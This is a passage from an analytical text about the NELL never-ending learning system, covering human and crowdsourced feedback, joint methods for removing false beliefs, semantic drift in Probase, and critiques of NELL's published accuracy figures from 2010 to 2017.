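Reviewing 182 predicates at five minutes each takes about 15 hours. NELL then took roughly three weeks to complete ten rounds, so the original plan of 10 to 15 minutes a day would have allowed four to six hours of review in that time. By October 2010 the ontology had about 490 predicates, which would take 41 hours to review at the same rate.

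In January 2011, Bryan Kisiel, who worked on NELL, wrote in *Thoughts on Watson?* (Danforth, 2011), a thread on the project's mailing list, that reviewing ten rounds of learning had become too much for one person, so the team had hurried to build a new system for collecting feedback. They also wanted NELL to identify automatically where it needed help, because they could no longer check everything it learned.

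### When "wrong" is too little information

Kisiel added that marking a claim right or wrong was useful for categories but much less so for relations. For example, NELL recorded that a screwdriver was a type of pest. Feedback that a screwdriver is not an animal would be more useful than marking the whole claim false, because it identifies which part to correct.

Sometimes the right verdict was unclear. NELL's beliefs also included "rabbits are pests", which the team considered true, but NELL classified pests as a kind of insect. Marking the belief as correct would have supported that mistake, while marking it as wrong would have rejected a true statement. The team had to add a way to mark a belief as wrong only in certain contexts.

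Kisiel expected synonyms to make this harder. Suppose NELL learns that Manhattan is also called the Big Apple, shortens the name to "Apple", and records that Apple owns New York's garbage trucks. A person will mark this as wrong, but the mark doesn't show whether the error is in the name or the ownership claim. Kobren, Monath and McCallum (2019), in *Integrating User Feedback under Identity Uncertainty in Knowledge Base Construction*, later studied this kind of uncertainty outside NELL. They stored each piece of feedback as a separate mention and developed an algorithm to integrate these mentions into an existing knowledge base. The algorithm did better than the baselines in 70% of experimental conditions.

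### Who supplied the corrections

The 85,088 labels averaged 1,467 a month, or 2.4 per predicate per month. They were spread unevenly, with a large burst between rounds 100 and 177, after the regular reviews began. Project members supplied most of the feedback in the first two years. Later, most came from visitors to NELL's website and its followers on Twitter. Popular Science's *AI Tweets “Little Beetles Is An Arthropod,” and Other Facts* (2010) reported that NELL was already posting new facts on Twitter in October 2010, such as that "dem franchise boys" was a music artist. In January 2011 the team was saving the replies but not yet using them.

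NELL's beliefs grew much faster than the feedback. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017) reports that NELL had 15 million beliefs when that project began in October 2012 and about 120 million when it ended in 2017. The labels collected by late 2014 amount to 0.6% of the first total and 0.07% of the second.

Those percentages make the feedback look less important than it probably was, because most of the beliefs had low confidence. The 85,088 labels equal 24% of the about 350,000 high-confidence beliefs NELL held at the start of the project, and 2% of the 3.97 million it held at the end. People probably also read many correct beliefs without labelling them, so they checked more beliefs than they labelled. But NELL couldn't treat an unlabelled belief as confirmed, because it had no record of whether anyone had read it.

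### What spot-checks miss

If a reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen entries from a category in which 5% of the entries are wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error is 92%. That chance falls to 39% if 1% are wrong and to 5% if 0.1% are wrong. At that last rate, a large category could still contain hundreds of errors, any of which could lead NELL to learn a bad pattern. Reading only the newest entries makes recent drift easier to notice but misses older errors that earlier reviews overlooked.

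Website visitors and Twitter followers are more likely to correct a funny or familiar mistake than an obscure one about arteries or insects, so some predicates may have gone months without a label. Mitchell and colleagues report only the average number of labels per predicate, which doesn't show how many predicates were neglected.

Correcting a fact may also leave the pattern that produced it in place. For example, NELL's pattern "Friday expressed X" for emotions probably came from news reports. It fits disappointment and concern, which were on NELL's early list of emotions, but it also fits approval and full support, which NELL had mistakenly added. Even if a reviewer removes every false entry, the true emotions still support the pattern, which can then extract new errors. NELL did use negative labels as training examples, but a few counterexamples may not outweigh many apparent successes.

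NELL continued to classify "cloud layer" and similar phrases as sports positions despite years of feedback. Followers could reject those phrases one at a time, but the useful correction would have been that ending in "layer" is not evidence of a sports position.

### Putting the questions to web users

Pedro and Hruschka (2012), in *Collective Intelligence as a Source for Machine Learning Self-Supervision*, tried to get more help without adding to the team's work. Their program, SS-Crowd, turned NELL's inference rules into questions, posted them on Yahoo! Answers, and combined the replies into a verdict. They called the general approach conversing learning. They tested it on the 10% of rules that most affected NELL's knowledge and compared the replies with the judgements of NELL's developers:

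| Type of question | How replies were counted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Individually | 85% | 51% | 61% |
| Open | Combined | 61% | 79% | 54% |
| Yes or no | Individually | 81% | 57% | 66% |
| Yes or no | Combined | 71% | 71% | 60% |

These results are weak. If precision and recall refer to valid rules and all the figures in a row cover the same questions, the last row implies that the developers considered about 69% of the rules valid. Approving every rule would then have been right 69% of the time, compared with 60% for the combined replies.

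Part of the trouble was that web users judged the rules more strictly than the developers did. NELL had learned that a team in the NHL plays hockey, but users objected that NHL could also stand for New Hampshire Lacrosse. SS-Crowd also discarded replies that it couldn't interpret. When asked whether an athlete plays for a team if the athlete's coach coaches that team, one user answered no, unless the coach works only for that team. This reply explained what was wrong with the rule, but it was too complicated for the program to use.

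*Autonomously Reviewing and Validating the Knowledge Base of a Never-Ending Learning System* (Pedro, Appel and Hruschka, 2013) describes a second experiment, in which the researchers chose questions by looking for suspicious beliefs. They used Prophet, a program that searches NELL's network of beliefs for regularities and flags pairs of beliefs that don't fit them. For example, if many athletes in the network play basketball and play in the NBA, Prophet can flag the pair of claims that Cristiano Ronaldo plays soccer and that he plays in the NBA.

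Prophet flagged 82 pairs of beliefs in NELL's knowledge base from the 100th round, and SS-Crowd collected 602 answers about them. Users judged that 39 pairs contained at least one false belief and that both beliefs were true in 40. The other three remained unresolved. One pair consisted of the beliefs that Manchester United played basketball and that it had won the UEFA Champions League. Users accepted both, and the researchers explained that the name referred to a basketball team as well as a soccer team.

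Pedro and colleagues didn't compare Prophet with random selection, so it's unclear whether finding an error in nearly half the pairs was better than chance. If 74% of NELL's beliefs were correct, as Carlson and colleagues estimated after 66 rounds, 45% of random pairs would contain at least one error, and Prophet would have had almost no advantage. If 90% were correct, only 19% of random pairs would contain an error, and Prophet's rate would be more than double that. Neither experiment measured whether NELL became more accurate after receiving the answers. Mitchell's team had also planned a trivia game, Polarity, in which players would judge beliefs that NELL had selected, but in their 2010 talk they described it only as "coming soon".

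### Feedback and coupling

The clearest sign that human checking helped is a chart in the same talk. It appears to show the precision of NELL's knowledge base falling from 90% to 71%, then rising to 87% by October 2010, after the regular reviews had begun. But deleting bad entries raises precision even if the learner doesn't improve. Suppose a category has 1,000 early entries that are 90% correct and 1,000 later ones that are 50% correct. Its precision is 70%. Deleting the later entries raises it to 90%, but NELL may make the same mistakes again.

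Carlson and colleagues' ten-round experiments measured the effect of coupling without human corrections. Neither they nor Mitchell and colleagues report a similar test of feedback, in which two copies of NELL use the same constraints but only one receives corrections. Mitchell and colleagues' later accuracy tests excluded every item that had received feedback, so answers that people had corrected directly did not raise NELL's measured accuracy. The corrections could still have improved its answers on other items, because NELL trained on them.

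Mitchell and colleagues also note that feedback declined over the years while NELL's reading accuracy rose. The later improvement therefore probably did not depend on an increase in corrections, but early corrections may have had lasting effects, and the team was also adding new components and more text.

In the mailing-list thread, a follower named Chris Troutner suggested an experiment that could have helped separate these effects. He proposed copying the knowledge base, letting the public correct the copy, and comparing its accuracy with the original's after a few months. Kisiel replied that the team would get to crowdsourcing eventually.

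## Finding and removing false beliefs afterwards

A program can also clean a copy of the knowledge base. It judges many candidates and beliefs together and picks the combination that best fits the extractors' confidence and the ontology.

### Choosing a consistent set

NELL promoted "Los Angeles county" as a city, and its exclusion veto then blocked the correct category, county, even after NELL found stronger evidence for that category.

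In 2012, Jiang, Lowd and Dou, in *Learning to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base using Markov Logic*, reopened decisions like this one. A Markov logic network is a list of logical rules with weights, which together give a probability to every way of marking the facts true or false:

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,n_i(x)\Bigr)$$

Here $x$ is one complete marking, $n_i(x)$ is the number of cases in which rule $i$ holds, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a rule has a weight of 2, each additional case in which it holds makes a marking $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely.

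The rules from NELL's ontology cover mutual exclusion, subsets, argument types and mirrored relations such as "team has player" and "plays for team". They have infinite weight, so the program cannot mark facts true or false in a way that breaks one. The evidence enters through softer rules of the form "if NELL proposed this fact, it is true". The weight of each is NELL's confidence in the fact multiplied by a number the program learns from labelled facts.

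Suppose that number is 3, and NELL's confidence is 0.8 for the city and 0.95 for the county. The weights are then 2.4 and 2.85. The two claims can't both be true, so three markings remain, and the formula gives the county a probability of 59%, the city 38%, and neither 3%. The order in which NELL found the claims doesn't affect these probabilities.

Evidence about categories can also decide between relations. NELL gave equal confidence to two candidates for a product that Adobe makes, "Acrobat reader software" and "Acrobat reader version". The first had more support as a product, so the network gave its relation to Adobe a higher probability.

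### Two links from the question

By its 165th round, NELL had more than 943,000 candidate facts, too many for the network to handle at once, so Jiang and colleagues worked on one domain at a time, such as sports. They started with the candidates they wanted to judge, added the facts within two links of them, and dropped the rest. Two facts are linked if a rule mentions both. For example, the claim that an athlete plays for a team is linked to the claim that the team is a sports team, which is linked in turn to the team's other relations. The program then estimated each fact's probability by random sampling and accepted those that reached 0.5.

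They tested this on 13 relations and 10 categories, mostly about sports, with 4,511 labelled facts for testing and another 9,887 for training. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. The last column below is calculated from their precision and recall:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False facts accepted per 1,000 true facts in the test |
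|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL's own promotions | 80.1% | 58.0% | 0.673 | 144 |
| Reweighted confidences, no ontology | 72.6% | 93.9% | 0.819 | 354 |
| Reweighted confidences and ontology | 73.6% | 94.6% | 0.828 | 339 |
| The same, plus patterns rated from human labels | 83.6% | 83.7% | 0.836 | 164 |
| Ontology and patterns, no human labels | 69.4% | 75.1% | 0.721 | 331 |

At this cut-off, the higher F1 comes mainly from accepting true facts that NELL had left out. None of these versions accepted fewer false facts than NELL did, and the version without human labels accepted more than twice as many.

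The ontology added only about one point of F1 to the reweighted confidences. It helped more with ranking, raising the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.804 to 0.874, compared with 0.765 for NELL. A stricter cut-off on that ranking could give a shorter, cleaner list.

Results varied widely between predicates. With human labels, F1 rose from 0.395 to 0.992 for the predicate linking athletes to their teams, but fell from 0.869 to 0.797 for the one linking countries to their capitals.

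### Three claims about Kyrgyzstan

*Knowledge Graph Identification* (Pujara, Miao and colleagues, 2013) replaced true and false with values between 0 and 1, using a framework called probabilistic soft logic. This makes finding the best values a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve quickly even with millions of facts. The paper also added rules for names that refer to the same thing. NELL had at least six entries for Kyrgyzstan, including "kyrgistan" and "kyrgyz republic", and had labelled it as both a country and a bird.

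One of their rules handles that conflict:

$$\text{Mut}(\text{country},\text{bird})\wedge\text{Lbl}(E,\text{country})\rightarrow\neg\text{Lbl}(E,\text{bird})$$

If $c$ is the truth value of "country" for some name $E$ and $b$ is the value of "bird", the rule is broken by

$$\max(0,\;c+b-1)$$

The program squares this amount and multiplies it by the rule's weight to get a penalty. It adds another penalty when a claim's value is below an extractor's confidence in it, and searches for the values with the lowest total penalty.

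Pujara, Miao and colleagues (2015), in *Using Semantics and Statistics to Turn Data into Knowledge*, illustrate the method with these confidence scores, two for each claim:

| Claim | Scores |
|---|---|
| Kyrgyzstan is a bird | 0.75 and 0.50 |
| Kyrgyzstan is a country | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| Kyrgyz Republic is a country | 0.90 and 0.55 |

The weights below come from the researchers' separate test on music data: 1 for extractor scores, 25 for matching names and 100 for the ontology. The first calculation covers only the claims about Kyrgyzstan. Values of 0.75 for "bird" and 0.80 for "country" would incur no penalty from the extractor scores, but they would break the exclusion rule by 0.55, for a penalty of $100\times0.55^2=30.25$. The total penalty is lowest at about 0.54 for "country" and 0.46 for "bird". Neither claim would pass the threshold in the researchers' main NELL test, which accepted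 facts above 0.55.

Suppose we add the third claim and the program is certain that the two names mean the same place. The matching rule brings their labels closer together, and the values for Kyrgyzstan move to 0.61 for the country label and 0.39 for the bird label, so only the country label passes.

### Results on NELL's facts

On the same test facts that Jiang and colleagues used, soft logic reached an F1 of 0.853 (77.7% precision and 94.4% recall), 18 points above NELL's promotions. Most of that gain doesn't need joint reasoning, because averaging the extractors' confidences and choosing the best cut-off gave 0.828. Removing the ontology rules lowered the full method's score to 0.826, while removing the rules for matching names left it at 0.853. The name-matching rules resolved the Kyrgyzstan example, but such cases were probably rare in a test mostly about sports.

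Soft logic took 10 seconds on a set of 70,000 facts, while Markov logic took between a few minutes and an hour. Soft logic could also process the whole knowledge base, producing 4.9 million facts in 130 minutes.

The whole knowledge base was a harder test, because the two-link neighbourhood leaves out some of the contradictions. If a test fact is that Kyrgyzstan is a country, for example, the neighbourhood doesn't include a rival claim that it is a city. With those claims included, F1 fell to 0.804, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.904 to 0.718, below NELL's. The researchers suggested that the rule weights, learned on the smaller problem, may have been wrong for the larger one. In 2015 they reported an F1 of 0.848 and an area of 0.892 for what appears to be the same experiment, without explaining the change, so it isn't clear how much the contradictions lowered the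 scores.

*Large-Scale Knowledge Graph Identification using PSL* (Pujara, Miao and colleagues, 2013) processed a snapshot of NELL from January 2011. Precision was 96% among the top-ranked 1% of facts, 90% among the top 10% and 74% among the top 25%. A user could therefore take a small, clean set from the top of the ranking but would find many errors further down.

In slides from 2017, Mitchell listed this kind of joint assignment as a "better approximation" than NELL's own method. He described the ideal as alternating between predicting all the beliefs together and retraining on them. NELL only approximated this by making limited updates in each round. By 2018, NELL still hadn't adopted the soft-logic method.

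### Pork, beef and chicken

Joint methods check which facts fit together, but not how an error got in. *Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction* (Li, He and colleagues, 2018) traced errors back to the accepted facts that had produced them, using the data behind Probase, a collection of "is a" pairs such as "a dog is an animal".

The Probase extractor uses a fixed set of patterns like Hearst's, so it can't learn a bad pattern, but it uses the pairs it has accepted to interpret ambiguous sentences. For example, in "food from animals such as pork, beef and chicken", the list could give examples of food or of animals. The extractor has already accepted that a chicken is an animal, so it assigns the list to animals and adds pork and beef to that category. In later rounds, these false pairs lead it to misinterpret other sentences about food.

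In its first round, the extractor collected 16.8 million distinct pairs from 326 million sentences, with precision above 90%. It eventually had 90.5 million pairs, but precision had fallen below 50% after five rounds.

Li and colleagues call a fact that sets off such errors a drifting point. Some drifting points are correct but ambiguous, like "chicken". Others are errors themselves, such as New York as a country, which came from a sentence that listed it among countries someone had toured. A classifier looks for both kinds. Its features include the number of rival categories that contain the word and the frequency of the words it brought in. Another feature is a score for how easily a random walk reaches each pair from the first round's pairs, which are the extractor's most reliable evidence.

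If a drifting point is itself wrong, the program withdraws everything extracted because of it. For an ambiguous one like "chicken", it reconsiders each sentence. These are the scores in the example:

| Word | Score as an animal | Score as food | Share for animal | Share for food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pork | 0.005 | 0.235 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| beef | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| chicken | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
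| Total | | | 0.53 | 2.47 |

Food has the higher total, so the program withdraws what the extractor took from this sentence. It subtracts one from the count of sentences supporting each pair. If the count for "pork is an animal" reaches zero, the program deletes that pair and withdraws anything extracted because of it, repeating the process for each pair it deletes. "Duck", which the extractor took from a sentence about animals because of "chicken", stays on the list.

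On 20 hand-labelled categories, precision rose from 43.05% to 89.21%. The program removed 91% of the errors and kept 94% of the correct entries. Mutual exclusion removed only 16% of the errors from the same finished lists, and type checking removed 15%. Those constraints can be more effective while a learner is running.

Li and colleagues also report large gains on two collections where the extractor learned new patterns. They report precision before cleaning of 30.2% on one and 40.7% on the other, but their counts of labelled patterns imply 88% and 83%. The reported and implied figures may measure different things, but the discrepancy makes these gains hard to interpret. The Probase results don't have this problem, since the counts match the reported precision.

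### Errors that support each other

A joint method can keep a false belief if other false beliefs agree with it. Suppose the third claim in the Kyrgyzstan example had been that the Kyrgyz Republic is a bird, with the same scores of 0.90 and 0.55. Kyrgyzstan would then score 0.56 as a bird and 0.44 as a country, so the program would accept that it is a bird. A drifting learner can easily produce such a claim, because patterns learned from sentences about Kyrgyzstan also match the country's other names.

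The cookies error might not produce a conflict. Without a competing category for computer files, the program would leave the false baked goods with values as high as the extractors' confidence.

Pujara and colleagues' test on music data avoided this difficulty. They damaged a database of artists and recordings at random, then tried to recover the original. Soft logic raised recall from 47.7% to 71.4% and precision from 94.6% to 97.0%. But random errors rarely support each other. The researchers also gave the false facts an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 for true ones, whereas entrenched errors in NELL often had high confidence.

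Tracing errors to their source works better against a false cluster, because it doesn't depend on the cluster breaking a rule. It can still fail if the errors support each other in a circle. Suppose the extractor used "beef" to misread a second sentence, adding to the count for "pork", and used "pork" to misread a third, adding to the count for "beef". Withdrawing the original sentence leaves each pair with a count of one, so the program deletes neither. To remove them, it must also identify pork or beef as a drifting point. Li and colleagues' classifier found about 95% of labelled drifting points, so it would probably catch most such circles.

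The method also needs a record of which fact led to which extraction. Mitchell and colleagues write that NELL stored the provenance of each belief, but many of its errors had no single origin. When a classifier has used thousands of beliefs to learn that phrases ending in "layer" are sports positions, there may be no single belief to withdraw.

None of these experiments fed the cleaned facts back into the learner. A cleaned copy of NELL's knowledge base would be more useful to its readers, but NELL would still have its bad patterns. McIntosh and Curran's filter failed on finished word lists for the same reason.

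### Collections drawn from a language model

Plausible errors are a larger problem in knowledge bases built by questioning a language model. The audit of the GPT-4o-mini collection rated about twice as many claims merely plausible as true. Type checks and exclusion rules might catch some of the claims rated neither true nor plausible, but they would accept most of the plausible ones. Merging different names for the same thing removes duplicates, but an invented fact can be as consistent across those names as a true one.

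Errors should be easier to roll back in such a collection, because the program can record which answer led it to each new item. It would still have to check the items one by one, since a false answer can lead to a real person or place about which the model's other answers are correct. The topic checks in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* and *LLMpedia* can stop some bad branches from growing. They would keep a modern footballer out of a collection about ancient Babylon, but an invented Babylonian king could pass. Deleting the king later would correct the collection, but the model would probably name him again if asked the same question.

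## NELL's record from 2010 onward

The published estimates of precision for NELL's whole knowledge base appear to end in October 2010. Later tests measured how well NELL could extract facts rather than what share of its stored facts were true.

### The first 67 days

NELL's first published run lasted 67 days and 66 rounds and produced 242,453 beliefs. About 95% of them assigned a phrase to a category, and the rest were relations. Carlson and colleagues split the run into three periods of 22 rounds, sampled 100 beliefs from each, and had several judges assess them. The last two columns below come from multiplying their precision figures by the number of beliefs promoted:

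| Rounds | Beliefs promoted | Precision | Correct, about | Wrong, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 79,700 | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 55,300 | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 43,400 | 32,700 |
| All | 242,453 | 74% | 178,300 | 64,200 |

NELL promoted beliefs at a fairly steady rate, but it added nearly four times as many wrong ones in the last period as in the first. Each precision estimate is based on a sample of 100, so it is uncertain by 6 to 10 percentage points. The fall from 90% to 57% is far too large to be due to chance, but the fall from 71% to 57% is only just too large.

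The judges were lenient in some cases. They counted a fact as correct if it had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, because NELL didn't record when its beliefs were true. They also accepted "green leafy salad" as a vegetable. Some of the errors they did count were close to correct. For example, NELL had classified "Klingon Language" as an ethnic group and recorded that Southwest Airlines had a corporate office in San Diego, where it has none.

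### One bad category among fourteen

Carlson and colleagues also chose seven categories and seven relations at random from those with at least ten beliefs, and judged samples of 25 beliefs from each period. For six of the fourteen, this table gives the estimated precision and the number of beliefs promoted in each period:

| Predicate | Rounds 1–22 | Rounds 23–44 | Rounds 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
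| Card game | 40% of 584 | 20% of 552 | 0% of 2,472 |
| Team won trophy | 88% of 119 | 72% of 104 | 44% of 174 |
| Magazine | 96% of 1,235 | 68% of 788 | 80% of 664 |
| City | 92% of 4,311 | 80% of 3,362 | 96% of 1,002 |
| Vertebrate | 100% of 1,196 | 100% of 1,362 | 96% of 714 |
| Record label | 100% of 1,384 | 100% of 890 | 100% of 748 |

The unweighted average precision of the fourteen predicates fell only from 88% to 80%. When each predicate is weighted by the number of beliefs NELL promoted for it, the average fell from 92% to 59%, close to the decline for the whole knowledge base.

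Most of that difference comes from card games. In the last period, they made up more than a third of the beliefs promoted across all fourteen predicates, and every card game in the sample was wrong. Without card games, the weighted average fell only from 95% to 89%.

Fourteen predicates out of 178 show how a few bad categories could have caused the overall decline, but they are too few to show that this happened. An accurate category grows more slowly as it runs out of new members, while a category full of errors can keep growing. Errors then make up a larger share of each new batch, even if most predicates stay accurate.

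### Harder facts and self-made errors

Carlson and colleagues didn't estimate how much of the decline came from the remaining facts being harder to extract and how much from mistakes that led to more mistakes, but the promotion counts give some indication.

NELL seems to have been running out of easy cities to find, since it promoted about a quarter as many in the last period as in the first, and 96% of those were still correct. Card games look more like a case of errors producing further errors, since promotions more than quadrupled as precision fell to zero. The errors began with spam from casino websites, which the software cut into phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Once NELL had promoted phrases like that, it would have learned more patterns from casino pages.

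But spam could produce the same numbers without any feedback. If NELL learned its casino patterns in the first few rounds, those patterns might have kept finding more spam. This could be tested directly by stopping retraining after round 22, letting the existing extractors continue, and comparing their later output with that of the normal run. If both got worse at the same rate, harder facts and noisy text would explain the decline. Carlson and colleagues don't report such a test.

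### The 87% reported in the press

In October 2010, the New York Times article *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* reported that NELL had learned 390,000 facts with an estimated accuracy of 87%. That is 13 percentage points higher than the figure for the first run, even though NELL's newest beliefs had been becoming less accurate.

The 87% matches the last value on the chart that Mitchell and colleagues showed in their talk the same month. They labeled the chart's values as the precision of the extracted knowledge base, so the 87% seems to cover everything NELL held at the time, as the 74% did.

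New promotions alone could hardly have raised precision that much. The first run left NELL with about 178,300 correct beliefs. Even if all of the roughly 148,000 beliefs it added by early October had been correct, overall precision would have reached only 84%. While the knowledge base grew, the number of wrong beliefs fell, by these figures, from about 64,000 to 51,000, most likely because people deleted many of them in the reviews that began at the hundredth round.

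Expanding the ontology probably helped too. NELL had 182 predicates at the hundredth round and about 490 by mid-October, and each new predicate starts with the easiest facts. Sampling error could account for a few points, but neither the newspaper nor the talk gives the size of the sample behind the 87%, so this is impossible to check. The figure describes a knowledge base that people had recently cleaned, so it doesn't show how accurate NELL would have been on its own.

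### From thousands of beliefs to 117 million

Mitchell and colleagues report that by 10 July 2017, NELL had completed 1,064 rounds and held about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them with high confidence. The high-confidence count is the closest equivalent to the total from the first run in 2010, which included only promoted beliefs, and is about 16 times as large. The full 2017 count is more than 480 times the 2010 total, but it includes every claim in the knowledge base, whatever its confidence.

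This table puts the published totals together:

| Date | Rounds | Predicates | All beliefs | Promoted or high-confidence beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 67 days | 66 | 178 | not reported | 242,453 |
| October 2010 | 160 | about 490 | not reported | about 440,000 |
| October 2012 | not reported | not reported | 15 million | about 350,000 |
| November 2014 | 886 | 607 | 89 million | 2 million |
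| July 2017 | 1,064 | 754 | 117 million | 3.81 million |

The 2012 figures come from Carnegie Mellon University's final report to the US Air Force. The report doesn't explain why NELL had fewer high-confidence beliefs in 2012 than promoted beliefs in 2010. Reviewers may have deleted some beliefs, NELL's confidence scores for others may have fallen, or the team may have changed how it counted.

In the 2015 version of their paper, Mitchell and colleagues noted that the growth in high-confidence beliefs had slowed, partly because NELL had already found most of the members of some categories. Growth then sped up, from an average of about 2,300 new high-confidence beliefs per round up to November 2014 to about 10,000 per round over the next 178 rounds. During those 178 rounds, the team added new relations, more web pages and the component that learns word embeddings.

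The definition of high confidence may also have contributed, because a belief qualifies if two components agree on it. Each relation had three classifiers in the 2015 paper and four in the 2018 paper, which raised the number of pairs that could agree on a belief from three to six. More beliefs could therefore qualify even if the evidence for them was no better.

For this reason, the number of high-confidence beliefs is a poor measure of quality. Carnegie Mellon University told the Air Force that the knowledge base had grown about tenfold "in size and in quality". The only figure it gave for the quality of the knowledge base itself was the increase in high-confidence beliefs, from about 350,000 to 3,967,568. NELL assigned those confidence levels itself, and it had also assigned high confidence to its mistake about persistent cookies.

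### The reading test

The best evidence that NELL improved comes from a test of its old versions. NELL's state at any time depends entirely on its knowledge base, so Mitchell and colleagues could recreate an earlier version by retraining NELL's components on the knowledge base from that round. They recreated 12 versions this way, from round 166 in 2010 to round 1,026 in November 2016. Each version then searched web text for instances of the same 31 predicates and ranked what it found by confidence.

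The researchers looked at the top 1,000 predictions for each predicate. They left out any that people had ever given NELL feedback on, so that it couldn't score well by repeating corrections. Judging every remaining prediction would have taken too long, so for each version and predicate they judged:

- all of the top 10
- 20 chosen at random from ranks 11 to 100
- 20 chosen at random from ranks 101 to 1,000

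Many predictions appeared in several versions' lists, so the team needed only about 11,000 judgements. The 2015 paper gives the same total for ten versions, so the number in the later paper may be out of date. At the lowest ranks, each judged prediction represents 45 others, so that part of the estimate is rough.

The score is mean average precision, which depends on the order of the list as well as the number of correct items. For one predicate, average precision is usually calculated as

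$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k}\text{precision of the top }k$$

where $R$ is the number of correct items and the sum covers only the ranks $k$ that hold one. Suppose two versions of NELL each propose five rivers, three of them real. If the real ones come first, the precision at each of their ranks is 1, so the score is 1. If they come last, the precisions are 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the score is 0.48. Both lists are 60% correct. The mean of these scores over all 31 predicates is the mean average precision.

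This measure suits predicates with few members. There are only eight planets, so a list of 1,000 different proposals can't be more than 0.8% correct, but it can still score 1 if all eight are ranked first.

The score rose from 0.30 to 0.55, according to Carnegie Mellon University. A score of 0.55 doesn't mean 55% of the predictions were correct. Mitchell and colleagues call the score an estimate but don't explain in their papers how they calculated it from the sampled ranks.

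One feature of the test probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. Nearly all human feedback marked beliefs as wrong, and the researchers removed those items from every version's list, including versions that predated the feedback. This removed some of the mistakes that would have lowered the early versions' scores.

### What a burst of corrections did

Mitchell and colleagues also measured the precision of each version's ten most confident predictions per predicate. It rose gradually and reached 85% in November 2014. For the top 25, it was 84%.

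The exception was the version from round 166, which did better than those from rounds 261 to 731. Mitchell and colleagues call this a temporary boost in accuracy and attribute it to human feedback, since 31% of all the feedback NELL had received by 2014 came between rounds 100 and 166.

If they are right, people's corrections helped NELL even with items nobody had corrected, because the test left out the corrected ones. But the benefit faded when the feedback slowed, and NELL took more than 500 rounds to do as well again. The test didn't include a version of NELL from before the corrections, so it can't show how large the benefit was. It also can't rule out that NELL did well at round 166 for another reason, such as the many new predicates added around then.

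### Better extraction and stored beliefs

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the researchers tested what each version of NELL extracted after retraining, rather than a random sample of its knowledge base. The rise from 0.30 to 0.55 therefore doesn't show that the knowledge base became more accurate. The Air Force report can give that impression because it describes the test as covering the 1,000 most confident beliefs NELL held for each predicate.

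Up to round 886, the versions differed mainly in the knowledge base they trained on, so a higher score suggests that the later knowledge base was a better source of training examples. A larger knowledge base could be a better source even if a smaller share of it was correct. Suppose an early knowledge base has 1,000 beliefs that are 90% correct and a later one has 10,000 that are 80% correct. The later one supplies 8,000 correct examples instead of 900 and could produce better extractors, but it also contains 2,000 errors instead of 100.

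The test also covered at most 31,000 of NELL's 117 million stored beliefs, or less than 0.03%, because it used only the top 1,000 predictions for each of 31 predicates. All the predicates came from the initial ontology, so the test excluded relations that NELL or its researchers had added later. Low-confidence beliefs, which made up 97% of the knowledge base, would rarely have ranked high enough to be tested. Since even the ten most confident predictions per predicate were wrong 15% of the time in 2014, the typical stored belief was probably much less reliable.

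The last two points on the chart aren't fully comparable with the rest. The researchers used the web as it was in November 2014 for all versions up to that month, but used the web as it was at the later dates for the 2015 and 2016 versions. Some of the final rise could therefore come from changes in the web.

Other researchers' work gives only partial evidence of NELL's accuracy. In the 2012 test by Jiang, Lowd and Dou, about 80% of NELL's promotions were correct, but the promotions tested were mostly about sports. Later researchers built a benchmark called NELL-995 from NELL's beliefs and used it to compare programs that predict missing facts. A program scores well on it by predicting NELL's beliefs, so a good score is not evidence that those beliefs were true.

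### Strong and weak predicates

NELL's accuracy in later years still varied greatly between predicates. Mitchell and colleagues report that precision over its 1,000 most confident predictions was well above 95% for rivers, body parts and physiological conditions, but well below 50% for machine learning authors and for capital cities of countries.

The measure partly explains the result for capitals. The world has only about 200 countries, so a list of 1,000 different capitals would be mostly wrong, although variant names could add correct entries. Machine learning has many more authors than that, so the same limit doesn't explain NELL's errors in that category.

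Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2015 that NELL tended to misclassify phrases ending in "layer" as sports positions, and they described the error again in almost the same words in 2018. Much of the 2018 paper repeats the earlier one, so the second description doesn't prove that NELL was still making the error in 2017. Neither paper reports a fix.

Other faults came from parts of NELL that could not learn. It used a fixed procedure to find noun phrases, so training could not improve how it split sentences into phrases. In the first run, it had promoted "Proceedings" as a publication, probably because the software had cut off the rest of a title.

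NELL also had no general way to record when a fact was true. Carnegie Mellon University called this one of NELL's greatest unsolved problems. It mattered more over time, because a belief about a coach or chief executive could be correct in 2010 and out of date by 2017. Under the 2010 judging rules, such a belief would still count as correct.

### Full categories and missing self-checks

NELL found the names of most countries in its first few hundred rounds but continued to search for more. In the planet category, it later proposed "counter earth", a hypothetical planet on the far side of the Sun, and "asteroid ida".

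Searching a full category wastes effort and gives errors more chances to be promoted. Suppose 1,000 false country names each have a 0.1% chance of promotion in any round, and NELL never removes them. NELL would promote only about one in a typical round, but after 500 rounds it would have promoted about 390, more than the number of real countries. The later version of NELL could reduce the total by dropping beliefs, but stopping the search would be simpler.

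NELL had no component for detecting when its new entries for a category were no longer useful, which it needed to stop at the right time. In 2015, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a method for estimating accuracy from agreement between components would "soon" let NELL assess itself. The Air Force report from October 2017 still lists the method as a planned addition, and the 2018 paper repeats the 2015 sentence.

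The 2015 paper also reports that the team was upgrading the Knowledge Integrator to use soft logic, the method that Pujara and colleagues had tested on NELL's facts. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues described the upgrade only as something that would help in the future.

### NEIL, the image learner

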